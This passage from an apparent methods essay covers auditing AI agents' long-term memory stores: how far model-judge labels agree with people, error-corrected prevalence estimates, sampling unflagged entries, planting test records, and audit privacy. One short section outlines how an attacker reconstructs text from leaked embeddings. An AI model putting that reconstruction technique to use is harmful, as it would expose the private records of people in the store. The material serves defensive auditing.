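A model can shorten the list. Yang and colleagues had one judge whether a memory contained the specific information requested in a question, without showing it the correct answer. They ran the removal test on 32 of the pairs it picked, all of which their main selection method had missed. Adding the memory raised the share of correct answers from 15.6% to 50.0%. In 42 comparison pairs, the share fell from 14.3% to 11.9%. This kind of shortlist would probably favour records that answer a question outright, such as the name of Dana's husband. It might well leave out the note about her anxiety, which could improve a booking without answering a question.

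The software should vary the memory's position between repeated runs, since position can change the result. Repeating exactly the same run is a weak check. When Yang and colleagues repeated a run within a session, they kept the memory in the same position, and the results agreed every time.

### Combining and comparing partners

Once the claims have labels, the software should give a judge everything the store holds about one partner at once, because a reader can piece together a secret from what surrounds it. *MemCut* (2026) tested this with 456 designed secrets, each with a known trail of evidence. Even after the researchers deleted the message that disclosed the secret and ten more that a model had selected, a reader could still recover 39–76% of the secrets from what remained.

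Comparing an agent's records about different partners could show whether it speculates more about some people than others. Raw counts would mislead, because an agent records more about people it deals with often. Suppose it holds 40 claims about Sam after 200 messages and 10 about another colleague, Priya, after 20 messages. It has recorded more about Sam in total but 2.5 times as much about Priya per message. If four of the claims about Sam and five of those about Priya are inferred traits, the auditor should look at why the agent inferred half of Priya's record but only a tenth of Sam's.

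### How often model judges agree with people

All of this depends on the judge's labels. Several studies have compared such labels with those of human annotators:

| Study | What the judge decided | Agreement with people | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Whether an entry contains personal data | 74% | 88% |
| Dash and colleagues | Which mental states it describes | 93% | 96% |
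| Dash and colleagues | How well the conversation supports it | 93.7% | 99% |
| Ma and colleagues | Whether the user had revealed a fact | 82.6% | – |
| Jarin and colleagues | Whether an answer contains a planted fact | 99% | – |

Jarin and colleagues' judge had the easiest task because it was given the correct answer. If the planted illness was ulcerative colitis, for example, the judge only had to check whether the assistant mentioned it. People also found this easy, and the two annotators' agreement score was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

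Deciding what counts as personal data is much harder. GPT-4o had to apply a legal definition without an answer key, and the two human annotators disagreed on about one case in eight. For example, "Dana books meetings for the Lisbon office" contains personal data under the GDPR's broad definition, but reasonable annotators could disagree about it under GPT-4o's narrower instructions.

Mental states are easier partly because GPT-4o had instructions to look for explicit signs, such as "feels" or "wants". The 93% is also less impressive than it looks, because most categories are rare. Measured against GPT-4o's own labels, a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 90% of the time, averaged over the seven categories. Dash and colleagues don't report a measure that corrects for this, but Ma and colleagues' 82.6% corresponds to only 0.61 on a corrected scale where 0 is chance and 1 is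 perfect agreement.

Even a judge that is right 99% of the time can be too inaccurate when the result is close to zero. After Jarin and colleagues had deleted everything they could, Claude disclosed the planted fact in about three of its 498 answers (0.6%) to specific questions following ordinary conversation. A judge with a 1% error rate could wrongly label that many answers as disclosures, so somebody should read those three answers before concluding that Claude remembered anything.

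### How label errors change the totals

An agreement rate doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes. For that, an auditor needs its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity, the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. The share of entries that the judge flags combines correct flags with false ones:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

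Rearranging this gives a correction from epidemiology that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 28% of entries as personal data, with an invented sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90. The corrected share is

(0.28 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.18 / 0.70 ≈ 26%

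In a store of 1,000 entries, about 257 would contain personal data. The judge would find 206 of them and wrongly flag 74 others, for a total of 280 flagged entries. That total is close to the true 257 because the 51 missed entries offset most of the false flags. But an auditor who deleted every flagged entry would delete 74 by mistake.

The correction can be much larger. If the two values were swapped, with sensitivity at 0.90 and specificity at 0.80, the same 28% would correspond to a true share of about 11%.

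Dash and colleagues also found personal data in 28% of entries, but they don't publish the judge's sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't correct the figure for the judge's errors. Even if GPT-4o labelled exactly 74% of all entries correctly, in line with its agreement rate, the true share could be anywhere from 2% (if every mistake was a false flag) to 54% (if every mistake was a miss). It is presumably well inside that range, but readers can't tell where from the agreement rate alone.

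*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) gives a real example of such an adjustment. A model flagged signs of mental ill health in 29.4% of 2,977 police incident logs. After the researchers adjusted for the errors that human reviewers found, the estimate fell to 22.9% (95% confidence interval: 19.4% to 26.7%).

The interval matters because sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. In the invented example, the auditor has 2,050 entries and measures the judge's errors on 100 randomly chosen entries that people have labeled. Lee and colleagues' large-sample formula gives a range of roughly 16% to 35% around the corrected 26%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels, so running the judge on more entries would barely narrow the range.

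### When nearly every flag could be false

Rare categories are the hardest to count. If a judge flags 1% of entries and its specificity is 0.99, the numerator of the correction is 0.01 + 0.99 − 1 = 0. The judge would flag 1% of entries even if the store contained no true cases, so every flag may be false.

Garimella's highly sensitive category was rarer than that, with 84 of 12,112 entries. A specificity of 0.99 would produce about 120 false flags, so GPT-5's specificity on this category must have been at least 99.3%. That doesn't establish whether most of the 84 flags were right. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem at the image-sharing service Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They calculate that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half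 of all flags wrong.

A person can read 84 flagged entries in an afternoon and remove the false flags, but this won't reveal problems that were never flagged. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), model judges found only about a fifth of the problems in conversations with transaction agents. If such a judge finds no problems, that is almost no evidence of how many there are.

The auditor therefore has to sample some entries that the judge did not flag. Suppose a person reads all 84 flagged entries and a random one in 50 of the rest (about 240 entries). If 60 of the flagged entries and one of the sampled entries are highly sensitive, the estimated number of highly sensitive entries is 60 + 50 = 110, because each sampled entry represents about 50 unflagged ones. Finding a second in the sample would raise the estimate to 160, so the estimate is rough. Dobi and colleagues use a more refined version,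 in which content with a higher risk score is more likely to be sampled and each item is weighted by the inverse of its probability of being sampled.

Another approach is to correct the figures only within a subset that a first search picks out. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looked for pregnancies in police crash reports. At a rate near one in a thousand, even a very good model would produce more false positives than true cases. The correction was stable within the subset, where about 78% of reports were true cases, but it can't recover cases that the first search missed.

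### Errors that differ between partners

Comparisons between partners can also go wrong because a judge may be more accurate for one partner than for another. Fiedler (2026) studied the equivalent problem with AI models in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two judges marked two models' answers to biology questions, and both judges were much less reliable on one model's answers. Using the same correction for both models could put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

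The size of this error depends on the denominator of the correction formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1. A denominator of 0.1 multiplies any error in the numerator by ten.

The same thing could happen to Sam and Priya if the agent writes about one in English and the other in Portuguese. Dash and colleagues checked GPT-4o's personal-data labels only on English entries, although many of their donors wrote mainly in other languages. An auditor who wants to compare partners should have people check a sample of labels for each partner, or at least for each language.

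### Labelling 12,112 entries for under $10

Automated labeling is cheap and fast. Garimella had GPT-5 label all 12,112 entries on nine dimensions, such as whether an entry contained health information or identified a third party. The whole analysis took him a few hours with two AI coding agents and cost less than $10 in model fees, or under a tenth of a cent per entry. A person spending one minute on each entry would need about 200 hours to read them all once.

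He writes that the results "may not be fully correct" and need manual checking. So the part of an audit that takes the most work is now finding out how far to trust the labels. Jarin and colleagues had two people label 500 answers to check this. They also used the result to choose their judge. GPT-4.1 scored 99% on the sample, and the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini scored 94%.

Collecting the data from commercial products can also take longer than labelling it. Jarin and colleagues wrote software that operated the assistants' websites because the companies' programming interfaces don't include long-term memory. They still had to log in and solve the websites' bot-detection tests by hand. The software ran for about 400 hours over two months.

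### Predicting what ChatGPT would save

Dash and colleagues also trained models to imitate the part of ChatGPT that writes memories. Such a model would be useful to an auditor who has someone's conversations but not the saved memories. According to Zaman and Hoque, ChatGPT's current data export includes the conversations but not the memories.

The researchers used three open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters. They either trained a model further on about 87 real memories from five people or put ten examples in its prompt. The model then received a user's message with some context and wrote the memory that ChatGPT might have saved. Two of the researchers compared these predictions with ChatGPT's actual memories and rated 78% of the predictions from further training and 84% of those from prompting as highly similar.

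These figures measure how well the imitations predict the wording of a memory, not whether ChatGPT would save one. ChatGPT had saved memories after only 2,050 of the 22,971 messages, or 9%, while the imitations produced one for every message in the test. The researchers used this output to estimate that the share of memories with sensitive content would rise from 28% to between 32% and 35% if ChatGPT saved something every time. The imitations also learned from the old list of saved memories, so they may not accurately predict the profiles that dreaming now generates.

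The same models can rephrase a message before the user sends it, so that ChatGPT has less to record. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test with about 36 messages, GPT-4o judged that 94–100% of the new versions revealed less about the user than the originals. The researchers found that 87–91% of the new versions still led to a useful answer. The test compared the wording of the messages and didn't measure whether ChatGPT saved fewer memories. A person who asks every week for strategies for quitting would still leave fairly clear evidence that they use cannabis.

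### Checking the audit with planted records

Samples labeled by people show how the software performs on real entries, but they contain few examples of rare categories. The auditor can add examples with known labels to a copy of the store. If they add 50 inferred traits and the software finds 40, its sensitivity on those records is 0.80. They should also add 50 decoys, such as "Dana is writing a story about an anxious accountant". If the software labels five of these as claims about Dana's feelings, its specificity on the decoys is 0.90.

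The auditor must plant the invented records in a copy of the memory store, since the agent might otherwise act on them. Planted records are probably clearer than real ones, so the results may overstate how well the software works. Planting facts in conversations, as Jarin and colleagues did, tests more of the process because the agent has to write the records itself. But if the audit then fails to find a record, it could be because the agent chose not to write one or because the audit missed it.

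To test the safeguards that keep the memory writer from seeing the later task, Yang and colleagues introduced the faults that the safeguards should catch and required each check to raise an alarm. An auditor could similarly hide a file in an unusual folder and see whether the copying step finds it.

Rescoring with a different judge is a weaker test than the human check, because different models can share the same mistake. When Ma and colleagues rescored their results with other models and reworded instructions, the ranking of the memory systems changed only where the original scores were less than 0.03 apart, so the ranking is unlikely to have depended on one model's quirks. The auditor should also repeat the human check whenever the judge changes. Dobi and colleagues keep monitoring their judge because a model update or a new kind of content can alter its error rates.

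### What the software can miss

Software that reads only text will miss numerical records such as Chu and colleagues' saved scores. It should at least list every file and table it couldn't interpret, so that nobody assumes they are empty. It should also list any text that exceeds the judge's input limit, as Mem-T's stores did.

Embeddings are usually stored with the text they represent, but copies can end up elsewhere, such as in a cache. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) examines attacks by someone who has only the embeddings and can use the same embedding model. The attacker collects many texts with their embeddings, trains a model to reconstruct text from embeddings, and improves each guess by embedding it again. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that embeddings found without their text are anonymous.

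Software that starts by copying the store can't audit hidden profiles in commercial products. Automated questioning can reveal some of their contents, but it can't produce the list of entries that the other steps need.

### The privacy of the people in the store

An automated audit reads every record, including those nobody has looked at before. Its output can be more sensitive than the store itself, because a file of the 84 most sensitive entries out of 12,112 would save a thief from having to search for them. The auditor should publish counts instead of entries where possible, delete the working files afterwards, and keep the results out of any folder the agent can read, or they may become part of its memory.

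Sending entries to an outside company's model exposes them to another organisation. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o partly because the donors' conversations had already been with OpenAI's models, and they used an education account that restricts training on the data. This reasoning wouldn't apply to an audit that sent Claude's memories to OpenAI.

Processing the entries locally avoids the problem. Dash and colleagues ran their imitation and rephrasing models on their institute's own servers, where each message took 130 to 390 milliseconds. At 390 milliseconds each, 12,112 entries would take about an hour and 20 minutes. They didn't test these models as judges, so an auditor would have to measure the models' errors before using them that way. For medical records, a somewhat less accurate local judge may still be the better choice, because the auditor can correct a total for known errors but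 can't undo a disclosure.

Redaction is of limited help. Zaman and Hoque describe how software replaced names, places and phone numbers in the donated conversations, but many names remained in the memories that Garimella labelled. Redaction also makes it harder to match entries to partners. Replacing "Sam" with the same code everywhere would preserve the match, but also the links between entries that can reveal a secret.

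Donors may also be unable to withdraw their consent after sharing their data. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) treats moving private chats into research as a question of contextual integrity. The study's consent form warned donors that the researchers could not delete a history on request, because they kept no link between the person and the data in order to protect donors' identities.
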